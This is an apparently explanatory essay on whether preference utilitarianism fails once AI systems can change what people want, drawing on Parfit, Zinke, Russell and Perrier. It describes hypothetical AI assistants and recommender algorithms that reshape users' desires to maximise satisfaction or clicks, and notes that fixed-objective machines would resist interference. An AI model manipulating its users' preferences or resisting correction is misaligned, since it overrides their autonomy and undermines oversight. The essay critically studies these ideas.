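# Desire-based utilitarianism when AI can change what people want

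## What desire-based utilitarianism says and why it appeals to AI designers

Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the desires of everyone it affects. Like other utilitarian theories, it judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, but unlike older versions, it defines wellbeing as the satisfaction of desires. The economists and philosophers who developed it in the twentieth century mostly treated people's desires as given. AI systems now choose what people read, answer their questions and keep them company, and in doing so they may change what people want. Critics argue that the theory fails in such conditions because changing a person's desires can increase satisfaction as much as helping her does, or more, though whether they are right depends on exactly what the theory claims.

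### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what makes a life go well for the person living it. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, separates it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good *for* the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the donor is a separate question. Money is useful to a person but isn't part of her wellbeing.

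Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, while hedonists hold that it consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Hedonism is plausible because it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it. Desire theorists often argue for their view with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives you any experience you like for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you are on it. Someone who wants to write a great novel and plugs in will have the experience of writing one without actually writing it. She gets all the pleasure but doesn't get what she wanted, so if we think she has lost something, the desire theory can explain what it is.

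Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. An example from John Rawls divides them from desire theorists. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A desire theorist has to accept that counting grass may be the best life for her, while an objective-list theorist will think she is wasting her life. Crisp calls the case "bedrock", which seems right because people who disagree about it have few further premises to appeal to.

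Utilitarianism combines a theory of wellbeing with two other claims. In *Subjective theories of well-being*, Heathwood (2014) divides classical utilitarianism into three claims: we ought to make the world as good as we can, the world gets better just when the creatures in it become better off, and creatures become better off just when their balance of pleasure over pain improves. Replacing the claim about pleasure with the desire theory gives preference utilitarianism. A person can accept the desire theory and still reject utilitarianism, for example because she thinks rights limit what we may do for anyone's good.

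The essayist Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only that nobody builds them. Under desire-based utilitarianism, the towers should not be built because Dorothy's conviction is twice as strong as Chris's, regardless of the merits of domino towers.

### What counts as a satisfied desire

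On the standard version of the theory, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), a desire is satisfied if the thing desired happens, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. Derek Parfit imagined a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. You meet him once and strongly want him to recover, and years later, unknown to you, he does. The unrestricted theory implies that his recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible. One repair is to count only desires that the person knows have been satisfied. But this implies that a spouse's secret affair doesn't harm someone who never finds out, and many people think it does.

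The factual reading is important for judging AI systems. A user who wants a correct diagnosis may feel satisfied when a chatbot gives her a reassuring wrong one, but her desire is still frustrated. A high rating at the end of the conversation would reflect her feeling of satisfaction even though she didn't get a correct diagnosis.

Desire theorists also restrict which desires count. Suppose a skier wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a trip, which she then has to cancel. If it snows anyway, her desire is satisfied but she seems no better off. Most desire theorists therefore count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, and exclude instrumental ones. Heathwood notes that this may exclude some desires that should count. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's school report seems to benefit when he sees them, yet his desire may be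 merely instrumental.

Desire theorists must also choose between actual and idealised desires. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by appealing to what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant non-evaluative facts. Heathwood prefers to keep the actual desire. On his view, eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. This reply avoids having to specify the idealisation and the difficulties that idealisation brings. For example, a person may get nothing out of something that only her better-informed self would want.

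Finally, desire theorists can evaluate a life in more than one way. They can add up the satisfactions and frustrations of desire within it, or ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. These methods can lead to different conclusions, because someone may prefer a life with less satisfaction.

### Ingredient or evidence

Economists first used preferences to measure wellbeing. In 1920, Arthur Pigou thought that wellbeing consisted of states of consciousness, and he treated desires as signs of those states because desires could connect them to sums of money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took the satisfaction of preferences to be wellbeing itself. The desire theory requires this later view, which this report calls the constitutive view.

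The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2011) that satisfying preferences does not constitute wellbeing, even when the preferences are informed and rational. If "preference" meant a ranking of options by expected benefit to oneself, people would prefer what they believe is good for them, but only by definition. Economists instead use the word for a person's overall comparison of the alternatives, which includes her duties and her concern for others as well as her own interests. Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

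Hausman's alternative is to treat choices as evidence of wellbeing, whatever wellbeing turns out to be. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, the philosopher Gil Hersch says this works only if the person has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is aiming at her own wellbeing. Hersch describes someone who knowingly drinks water laced with arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply for millions of people is poisoned. She is informed and competent, but she isn't aiming at her own wellbeing, so her choice is no evidence that the drink is good for her.

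Hausman argues that economists can tell whether the conditions hold without first settling what wellbeing is, by relying on platitudes such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that the same platitudes equally support other measures, including surveys of life satisfaction and figures on life expectancy. When the measures give different results for a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to favour choices over the others. This seems a serious gap, because those are the cases in which a policy-maker needs help.

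The difference between the two views becomes clear when a technology can change desires. Suppose a man's phone has led him to want, for its own sake, to check a news feed all evening. On the constitutive view, satisfying this new desire adds to his wellbeing, just as satisfying any other desire would. On the evidential view, we first have to ask whether he is still a competent judge of what is good for him. If the feed has impaired his judgement, his checking is poor evidence of what is good for him, which may not have changed at all. The objection from changeable desires therefore applies mainly to the constitutive view. Those who hold the evidential view avoid it, but they eventually have to explain what wellbeing is, if desires are only evidence of it.

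The complaint that the theory becomes unusable should be considered in light of the difference between a standard of right action, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two can diverge. Crisp's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the parallel case of a hedonist who aims directly at pleasure and gets less of it because he can't lose himself in a book or a game. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly thought that people do better by following fairly simple moral principles most of the time and keeping utilitarian calculation for moments of critical reflection. An engineer could likewise accept preference utilitarianism as the standard but build a machine that never estimates anyone's desires and only follows a rule against steering its users' politics. Such a rule may solve the problem if the theory is merely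 too hard to calculate with, but no procedure will help if the theory gives the wrong verdict even after a perfect calculation.

### Why the theory attracts

The theory's main attraction is that it defers to the person concerned about what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi, one of its principal defenders, held that in judging what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This view draws support from an idea that Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that we can't benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about, at least if she still wouldn't care about them when rational and aware. Tomasik connects the theory with the Golden Rule. He would want others to satisfy his preferences, which is not always the same as making him happier, so he treats them the same way.

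The theory also doesn't require its users to rank ways of life. A desire theorist can accept that friendship and knowledge are good for people, and can explain why they look like universal goods by the fact that nearly everyone wants them. This is useful to a company whose product serves millions of people with different religions and ambitions, because the company doesn't have to say which of them live well.

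An observer can also, in principle, work out a person's utility function from her choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if her preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, there is a function *u* such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*. But *u* is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if *u* fits, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Her choices therefore fix neither the zero point nor the unit, so we can't use them alone to add her utility to someone else's. Tomasik gives the example of a billionaire who passes a girl shivering in the street. Most of us would like him to buy her a coat, but economists who refuse to compare one person's utility with another's can't count the purchase as an improvement if he would rather keep the money. A preference utilitarian has to make that comparison,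 which requires a judgement that can't be derived from people's choices alone.

Besides Harsanyi, the best-known defenders are Hare and Peter Singer in his earlier work, such as *Practical Ethics* (1979). Singer later moved to hedonism, which he defended with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

### Russell's proposal for machines

AI researchers were already close to this way of thinking, because their field took its idea of rationality from the same decision theory. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the result the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine chooses actions that can be expected to achieve it. He objects that outside the laboratory we can almost never write the objective down completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective would still pursue it, and would have reason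 to resist interference.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes a different design, which he restates in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It rests on three principles:

- The machine's sole aim is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
- At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

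Russell and his colleagues formalize this as an "assistance game". A human and a robot act together, and both aim to maximize the human's payoff, but in the basic version only the human knows what that payoff is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it as it watches her act.

A made-up example shows why uncertainty about its owner's preferences should make a robot defer to her. Suppose the robot is about to book her a holiday, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she would value the trip at +10 and a 40 per cent chance she would value it at −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot first gives her the chance to switch it off, she will do so if she doesn't want the trip and let it go ahead if she does, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the robot were certain of her preferences,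 it would gain nothing by waiting.

The calculation assumes that her view of the holiday is a fact for the robot to discover. If the robot could instead bring her to value the trip at +10, and if her new preference counted like any other, it could expect the full 10. Russell recognises this danger in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*, where he discusses the algorithms that select content on social media. These typically aim to maximise the probability that a user clicks. He argues that an algorithm can meet this objective better by changing users' preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by only learning what they like. He suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. His argument is mainly an inference from the algorithms' objective, and it doesn't show how large the effect is. He goes on to count the resurgence of fascism among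 the consequences, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

Russell's principles would replace the bad objective in the social media example, clicks, with human preferences. But a machine that aims only to satisfy preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Russell's list of open problems includes how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy", and how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time. He also raises a puzzle about consent, which the essay *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* takes up: if you now prefer A to B, could it ever make sense for you to choose to become someone who prefers B? Other critics, including the philosopher John Tasioulas, object to making preferences the measure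 at all.

### Training on human ratings

Russell's assistance games are largely a research programme. Preferences entered commercial AI more simply, through ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. In direct preference optimisation, the developer adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. Some developers also have a language model make the comparisons instead of people.

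Developers still appear to rely heavily on these methods. Li (2026) lists all of them as current practice in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich. Citing a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, she also reports that most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the assumption, often unstated, that a system that behaves in line with human preferences will behave in line with human values. Her brief surveys academic work rather than developers' training records, so it is decent evidence of which methods are in use but weaker evidence of how much of a given model's behaviour comes from ratings rather than written principles or other sources.

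Training on ratings is different from preference utilitarianism, though the two are easy to confuse. A rater states which of two answers she prefers, often on behalf of a user she will never meet, and that preference is very different from an intrinsic desire about her own life. When a language model does the rating, the link to anyone's desires is even less direct. To conclude that a highly rated system makes its users better off, one has to assume that the ratings reflect what users want and that getting it is good for them.

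Both suppositions are open to doubt. Li cites work on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li also cites a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't accommodate. If a person's choices break the consistency conditions, there may be no single utility function for an observer to recover. Li also reports that Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025) warn about developers recording preferences without the reasons behind them. A system trained on such data can't distinguish a considered preference from one produced by addiction or manipulation.

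## Scoring outcomes by satisfied desires, and why changing the person can win

On the constitutive view, it makes no difference to a person's wellbeing whether the desires she satisfies came from reflection or from manipulation. The critics' main argument starts from this indifference to origins:

1. The right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, and a person's wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of her desires.
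2. A desire counts as satisfied when its object is the case. We can therefore bring desires and facts into line either by changing the facts or by changing the desires.
3. Only the match between desires and facts adds to wellbeing. It makes no difference how the match came about.
4. In some cases, a technology makes changing desires so cheap that it produces more satisfaction than anything else we could do with the same resources.
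5. So in those cases the right act is to change people's desires.
6. But in at least some of those cases changing their desires would not be right, because it would not make them better off.

Steps 1 to 4 entail step 5, and step 6 contradicts step 5. Anyone who accepts step 6 must reject at least one of the first four steps. Critics reject the theory stated in steps 1 and 3.

The philosopher Alexandra Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* illustrates steps 2 and 3 with examples. If Ann prefers an apple to the banana she has, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, we can feed him or try to make him want to die. Zinke points out that nothing in the definition of preference utilitarianism requires us to change the facts rather than the preferences, since "nothing but the overall amount of preference satisfaction counts", although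 people usually take the theory to be about changing the facts.

Sen and Williams (1982) give a more general reason in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. They treat a moral principle as a rule about which information to leave out of moral judgements. Utilitarians consider only how much utility each person gets from an outcome, then add up the amounts. They therefore leave out the history of a person's desires.

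If we get Ann to prefer the banana, we replace her desire for the apple with a desire that the banana satisfies. We haven't satisfied her desire for the apple, so it is slightly loose to describe this as one of two ways to satisfy a desire. The argument therefore assumes that a desire stops counting once it has gone, or at least that new satisfactions can make up for its loss. Someone who counts only the desires a person had before the change will reject this assumption.

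### Mara's evenings

The simplest way to score an outcome by satisfied desires is to assign a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for more intense desires, and add them up. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) calls theories that work this way "Summative".

Mara, an invented person, has three intrinsic desires about how she spends her evenings: to write a novel (strength 8), to see her friends (6) and to watch a feed of short videos (2). At present she only watches the feed, so her score is 2 − 8 − 6 = −12.

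One AI assistant takes over her chores and correspondence, so she spends her evenings with her friends instead of on the feed. She still doesn't write the novel. Her score rises to 6 − 8 − 2 = −4.

Another assistant changes her desires and leaves her evenings as they are. After some months she has only a faint desire to write (1) or to see her friends (1), and a very strong desire to watch the feed (10). The assistant supplies the feed but leaves the other two desires unsatisfied, so her score is 10 − 1 − 1 = +8. The reshaping assistant raised her score by 20 points, while the helpful assistant raised it by 8.

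The reshaping assistant also wins under other scoring rules, and not by making Mara want things more, since the total strength of her desires falls from 16 to 12. If we rescale each set of desires so that the strengths sum to 1, the helpful assistant scores −0.25 and the reshaping one about +0.67. If we count only satisfied desires, reshaping wins by 10 to 6. If we count only frustrated ones, it wins by −2 to −10. The assistant doesn't need to give her a taste for the feed, either. Under the original rule, a Mara who wanted nothing would score 0, which is better than the −4 she gets from evenings with her friends.

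Reshaping doesn't always win, though. An assistant that got the novel written and also left time for her friends would score 8 + 6 − 2 = 12. The argument needs step 4 because novels take years of work, while the example supposes that shifting Mara's desires takes only some well-chosen recommendations.

Other people's desires matter too, since a utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing. Suppose two of Mara's friends each have a desire of strength 5 to see her. The helpful assistant now produces −4 + 5 + 5 = 6, while the reshaping assistant produces 8 − 5 − 5 = −2. On these totals, a utilitarian would choose the helpful assistant. But if the reshaping assistant can also make her friends stop wanting to see her, its total goes back up.

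### The same result without AI

Philosophers had this worry long before recommender systems, and their cases remove some of the distractions in Mara's.

Parfit imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies, so that won't happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

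You would presumably rather not become an addict, and you would later regret having become one. But given the facts as Parfit describes them, these desires would be fairly mild. You might dislike the thought of addiction, and always carrying supplies would be a nuisance. You would also wake every morning for the rest of your life with a very strong desire for the drug, and that desire would always be fulfilled. On a Summative theory, these fulfilled desires outweigh the milder unfulfilled ones, so Parfit has benefited you. He finds this implausible, and he thinks one need not be a hedonist to agree. Among desire theories, he prefers one that counts only what people want for their lives as a whole.

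Parfit's drug case is useful because the daily experience is neutral. Someone who dislikes what happened to Mara may be imagining that she feels dull or lonely in front of the feed, and so be objecting to bad experiences. In the drug case, the new desire's only effect on your life is that you now have to satisfy it.

Parfit gives another case against adding up fulfilled desires this way. You could have either fifty superb years, full of achievement and love, or an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If the second life is long enough, its small fulfilled desires add up to more than those in the first. Since nobody manipulates anyone in this case, it suggests that part of the problem is the adding itself.

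Zinke takes the idea to its limit with what she calls the preference adjustment machine. It first deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then gives them preferences of maximum strength for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. Once everyone is plugged in, they all want the world to be exactly as it is, and total satisfaction is as high as it can be for that population. The machine could raise it further by making more people. Preference utilitarianism then implies a duty to plug in ourselves and everyone else. Zinke adds that the result still seems wrong to her if the machine may only change the content of existing preferences and may not create new ones.

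A person's strong desire that nobody tamper with her desires is no obstacle, since the machine can change that desire first.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a less drastic device. He is married, devoted to his family and friends, and committed to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately and without difficulty remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He learns that taking it will raise his lifetime satisfaction. We can suppose that, unlike Mara, he starts with a life that is going very well by his own standards, and that he will never regret the pill, unlike Parfit's addict, who regrets the drug. The pill still counts as good for him if the satisfaction he gains outweighs what he loses.

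John Rawls (1982), in *Social unity and primary goods*, thought that such cases show what utilitarians take a person to be. If satisfaction is all that matters, he wrote, people must be ready to take up any new convictions, and "even to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever doing so promises more of it. Sen and Williams, who edited the volume, similarly objected that utilitarians treat persons as locations of utility, and care about them as individuals no more than someone studying national petrol consumption cares about individual petrol tanks. On this view, Arneson's marriage matters because of the satisfaction it brings him, so anything that brings more satisfaction can replace it. He presumably sees his marriage differently, and a theory meant to respect his preferences should reflect that.

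A defender might reply that nobody has such a pill, and that a theory that works for real cases is good enough. Parfit considers a similar defence of desire theories against critics who describe people with bizarre but fully informed preferences, and he thinks it inadequate. If we agree that what someone prefers could be bad for him in the imagined cases, we have given up the claim that his good consists in getting what he prefers. The reply is also weaker now than when Parfit wrote, since the cases become less imaginary as software becomes more able to change desires.

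### When it seems right to change a desire

Zinke argues that it is still sometimes acceptable to satisfy people by changing what they want, and she has two kinds of case in mind.

In the first, Ann is now your teenage daughter, and she longs to be a pop star. Her voice is terrible, and training won't help. You can't change the facts to suit her desire, so if you want her to have satisfied desires, you should try to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. Under the scoring rule, if her longing has strength 9, she loses 9 points for as long as it lasts. Replacing it with a satisfied interest in painting would turn that loss into a gain.

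Later Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea, but they can afford only one trip and want to go together. Both can be satisfied only if one of them comes to want something different. If each preference has strength 5, either destination gives 5 − 5 = 0, while getting Ben to like mountains and going there gives 5 + 5 = 10. Zinke suggests in a note that we can treat perverse desires the same way. If someone wants to torture a cat, his desire conflicts with the cat's, and hardly anyone would think we should leave his desire unchanged out of respect for it.

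These cases do show that a flat ban on changing desires is too strong. Zinke also argues, fairly, that the burden of proof falls on those who say it is good to satisfy only the preferences people already have. That restriction needs further defence, while the general idea that satisfying preferences is good has immediate appeal.

But the cases give much less support to the view that creating a satisfied desire makes someone better off. A hedonist would also redirect Ann, to spare her years of disappointment, and an objective-list theorist would do it because painting is worth doing. The parent uses ordinary means, such as showing Ann other things she might enjoy, and she remains free to ignore them. We might feel differently if the parent secretly drugged her to change what she wanted. Most of the benefit also seems to come from removing a hopeless longing rather than from adding a new interest.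 Someone who counted only frustrations could explain that benefit without accepting the second stage of Zinke's machine, which creates new desires. But they would still have to accept the first stage, which leaves people wanting nothing they lack.

Zinke concludes that preference utilitarianism is incomplete. Its defenders need a principle for deciding when to change the facts and when to change the desires, and she doubts that they can justify one without appealing to something like autonomy, which the theory doesn't value for its own sake.

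### Accepting the machine

Some utilitarians will see no need for any such principle and will just reject step 6. Zinke tells readers who aren't troubled by her machine that this is fine and that the rest of her paper won't interest them.

Their position is stronger than this brief treatment suggests. Parents, schools and advertisers that we mostly didn't choose helped shape the desires we already have. When we recoil from the machine, we are judging it by desires it would remove, so our reaction may show only that people with our desires don't like losing them. We also find it hard to imagine a machine that works as described. Anyone who offered to rewire our desires for our own good would probably be mistaken or dishonest, and a sensible suspicion of such people could easily affect our judgement of the imaginary case.

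The point about suspicion seems right, so we should trust our reactions to the machine less. The other points are weaker. The adjusted person wouldn't regret the adjustment, but the unadjusted person wouldn't regret going without it, so the absence of regret favours neither. Parents and schools do shape desires, but we ordinarily think this benefits a child when she comes to want things that are worth having, or that she can later make sense of having wanted. We don't think it is enough to make her want whatever she is going to get anyway.

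A utilitarian can consistently accept the machine, but she also loses much of what made preference utilitarianism attractive as a defense of her position. Harsanyi defended the theory because it defers to a person's own wants, and Tomasik because it fits the Golden Rule. Neither reason gives much support to the reshaping assistant, which acts against the wants Mara has now and serves wants she will have only because of the assistant. A utilitarian who endorses this still defers to the later Mara, but not to Mara as she is now.

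Few people who accept the machine in theory would want anyone to build it. They can say that we should follow a strict rule of asking for consent, because overriding people's wishes usually turns out badly and it destroys the trust that cooperation depends on. This is a sensible decision procedure, but it doesn't answer the critic, who was asking whether the change would be good for Mara in a case without these side effects.

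### Wrong verdicts, no verdict and spoiled evidence

People who say that preference utilitarianism fails when desires can be changed may mean that it gives wrong verdicts, that it gives no determinate verdict, or that the evidence needed to apply it has become unreliable. These three objections need separate answers.

The objection so far is that the theory gives wrong verdicts, not that it is unusable. In Mara's case the calculation is easy and the result is clear, but the critic thinks the result is false. The dispute therefore depends entirely on whether we accept step 6.

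The charge of indeterminacy arises because each set of desires favours a different option. Mara's case can be laid out as follows:

| | By her original desires | By her reshaped desires |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | 6 − 8 − 2 = −4 | 1 − 1 − 10 = −10 |
| Evenings with the feed | 2 − 8 − 6 = −12 | 10 − 1 − 1 = +8 |

Mara starts out preferring evenings with friends to evenings on the feed, but she would end up preferring the feed. The theory therefore doesn't determine which evenings are better for her until we specify which desires to judge by.

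Parfit describes a milder version of the problem. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will never regret either choice. His lack of regret can't show that he chose the better evening. If it did, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction.

He repairs this by counting the preferences he would have in each alternative and taking their strength into account. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed with *Lear*, then *Lear* gives him the better evening. This sounds reasonable for an evening at home. In Mara's case, it means comparing the −4 she would have with her original desires and her friends with the +8 she would have with her reshaped desires and the feed. That removes the indeterminacy but brings back the verdict that critics think is wrong, which is that we should reshape Mara. A critic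 therefore can't object that the same version of the theory is indeterminate about Mara and that it favors reshaping her.

Comparing −4 with +8 assumes that both numbers are on one scale, but a utility function drawn from someone's choices has no fixed zero point or unit. If we subtract 20 from every number on the reshaped Mara's scale, it fits her choices exactly as well as before, but her evenings with the feed now score −12 instead of +8. Her choices, before or after the change, don't determine which scale to use. An economist who relies on choices alone therefore can't compare the two Maras, just as they can't compare two different people. A preference utilitarian can't accept this conclusion, because she already needs to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and whatever allows her to do that should also allow her to compare Mara before and after.

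Showing that the two lives are incomparable wouldn't help a critic either. Arneson wrote that if a friend accidentally swallowed the pill in his example, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. If Mara's two lives can't be ranked, we have no reason, for her sake, to reshape her or to stop someone else from doing it.

The objection about evidence is different again, because someone who accepts the theory can still raise it. We usually find out what people want by watching what they choose. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that AI systems weaken this method because they recommend and persuade while also responding to people's choices. A system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to produce. Ruan writes that revealed preferences are then "not always exogenous evidence of welfare", where "exogenous" means arising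 independently of the system. Her example is an AI delegate that faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing that person's ability to revise it.

This weakens the evidence more for some theories of wellbeing than for others. Someone who holds the constitutive view and counts every present desire loses very little, since Mara's devotion to the feed is good evidence that she now wants to watch it. But if her wellbeing depends on something else, such as the desires she had before, those she would have on reflection, or a good for which desires are only evidence, we can no longer infer it from what she does.

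### Spoiled evidence in welfare economics

This matters especially to welfare economists, because they take people's preferences as given and use them to judge markets. Their best-known result, the First Welfare Theorem, holds that under certain conditions every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include markets for everything that matters to people, buyers and sellers who can't influence prices, and consumers who could always be made better off by some small change in what they have.

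To prove this, suppose some other feasible allocation would be better for Mara and no worse for anyone else. Mara's share of it must cost more than she has spent, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as they have spent, since otherwise they could have used the difference to buy something they liked better. The alternative as a whole therefore costs more, at current prices, than what people now have. But profit-maximising firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the alternative isn't feasible.

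The proof's step from "she would have bought it" to "it would have been better for her" is sound only if the preferences Mara shops with also measure her wellbeing. Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (April 2026), a paper on the First Welfare Theorem, makes this assumption explicit. In Perrier's model, a person's wellbeing depends on what she consumes, her rights over her own decisions, and the institutions around her. The theorem then holds if, among other conditions, nobody can unilaterally manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or "preference-formation process" unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it.

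Perrier shows how this condition can fail with the example of a firm that sells a service and also runs a technology for shaping its customers' attention and preferences. The market for the service may clear at a low price while the firm's influence on its customers, which has no price, harms them. Perrier concludes only that the proof of market efficiency no longer applies when the condition fails, not that the market is inefficient.

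The model also relies on Perrier's assumption that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent, for a person's wellbeing, to satisfying one she formed herself. Without this assumption, the proof could go through again for whatever preferences customers have when they shop, and the market could be efficient by the standard of the preferences the firm gave them. The failure of certification therefore depends on already thinking that the origin of a preference matters, so it isn't a neutral economic finding about desire-based wellbeing. According to step 3 of the critics' argument, the origin of a preference doesn't matter in the simple version of the theory.

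The Second Welfare Theorem is the converse of the first. Under further conditions, a government that wants a particular efficient allocation can reach it by redistributing wealth and then leaving people to trade. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, June 2026), a companion paper on this theorem, divides the process into three stages. The government announces prices, transfers and rights, then makes the transfers, and then people trade. The government calculates the transfers from people's initial preferences, so the plan can fail if someone changes those preferences after the transfers but before trade.

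Suppose a government gives Mara a grant just large enough for a writing course, having worked out that she would choose the course over anything else she could afford. Before she enrols, an app persuades her that she would rather have a premium subscription to the feed. She can afford the subscription, so she buys it. The government calculated correctly, but from preferences Mara no longer has. Perrier proves more generally that the intended allocation fails whenever the manipulated person can afford something she now strictly prefers to her intended share. The result doesn't apply to preference changes that leave the intended share her best affordable option, and Perrier treats a person's own learning and public information as harmless.

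Perrier calls this kind of influence a "manipulation externality". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, like factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. The neighbour's dislike of smoke stays the same however much the factory emits, so economists can estimate the damage from what she would pay to be rid of it, and tax the factory accordingly. But if the factory could make her like smoke, she would pay nothing for clean air, and the estimated damage would fall to zero. Perrier distinguishes manipulation from ordinary externalities because it affects the very thing economists use to evaluate the outcome.

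Economists have long written about persuasion and about preferences that depend on circumstances, and Perrier accepts that the underlying failures are familiar. On Perrier's account, AI changes their scale by letting firms engineer preferences. Both papers are theoretical and offer no new measurements of how often this happens.

Perrier's remedy in the April paper is a corrective price on manipulation, set according to how much an extra unit of it affects the victim's wellbeing. For smoke, a regulator can work out that effect from the neighbour's own preferences, but this won't work for Mara's app, because by the time anyone asks her she will say that the subscription was a good buy. The regulator would need to know what she wanted before the app influenced her, or what she would have wanted without it, and would also need a reason for using those desires to set the price.

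## Checking whether an AI system has changed what people want

The objection that preference utilitarianism gives wrong verdicts can rest on invented cases, such as Mara and her assistants. But the claim that AI systems already change what their users want, or have already spoiled the evidence of what they want, is about real users. Researchers have tested parts of that claim in several studies, most of them from 2025 and 2026. These studies give good evidence that chatbots can change what people believe and intend to do. The evidence that chatbots change what people want for its own sake is much more limited and comes mainly from one large trial.

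### What a study has to show

Suppose a real Mara used to spend her evenings with friends and now spends them on the feed. Her behaviour has changed, but her desires may not have. There are at least four explanations, and a researcher could test for each of them:

| Explanation | What has happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | She wrongly thinks her friends are too busy to see her | Tell her the truth and see whether she calls them |
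| Habit | She opens the app without thinking, though she would rather go out | Have her plan the evening in advance, or take the app off her phone for a week |
| Exploited desire | She has always enjoyed watching strangers quarrel, and the feed supplies endless quarrels | Measure the strength of that desire before and after |
| Changed intrinsic desire | She now wants the feed for its own sake, or has stopped caring about her friends | See whether the change survives correct information, a break in routine and time away from the feed |

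A system exploits a person's existing desire when it uses that desire to get her to do something. It shapes her desires when it changes what she wants or how much she wants it.

If the feed only exploits Mara's taste for quarrels, evenings with it still score −12 on her original numbers, so the theory correctly implies that they are bad for her. The same is true if she chooses the feed out of habit or because of a false belief. Only a change in her intrinsic desires can make the feed come out as the better option. But all four explanations are a problem for an economist who infers her desires from her choices, because in each case she picks the feed and appears to want it most. The objection about spoiled evidence therefore needs much less factual support than the claim that AI changes people's intrinsic desires.

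The system also has to have caused the change. Desires shift for many reasons, so a study must compare users' desires with a baseline of how they would have developed without the system. And the change has to last, though there is no exact threshold for how long. A craving that fades within days of the last conversation adds little to a lifetime's total of satisfied desires, whereas the desire in Parfit's drug case comes back every morning for life.

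### How much people change on their own

The baseline would be easy to find if people's preferences stayed the same when nobody interfered with them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral choices are. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices, and participants could do up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

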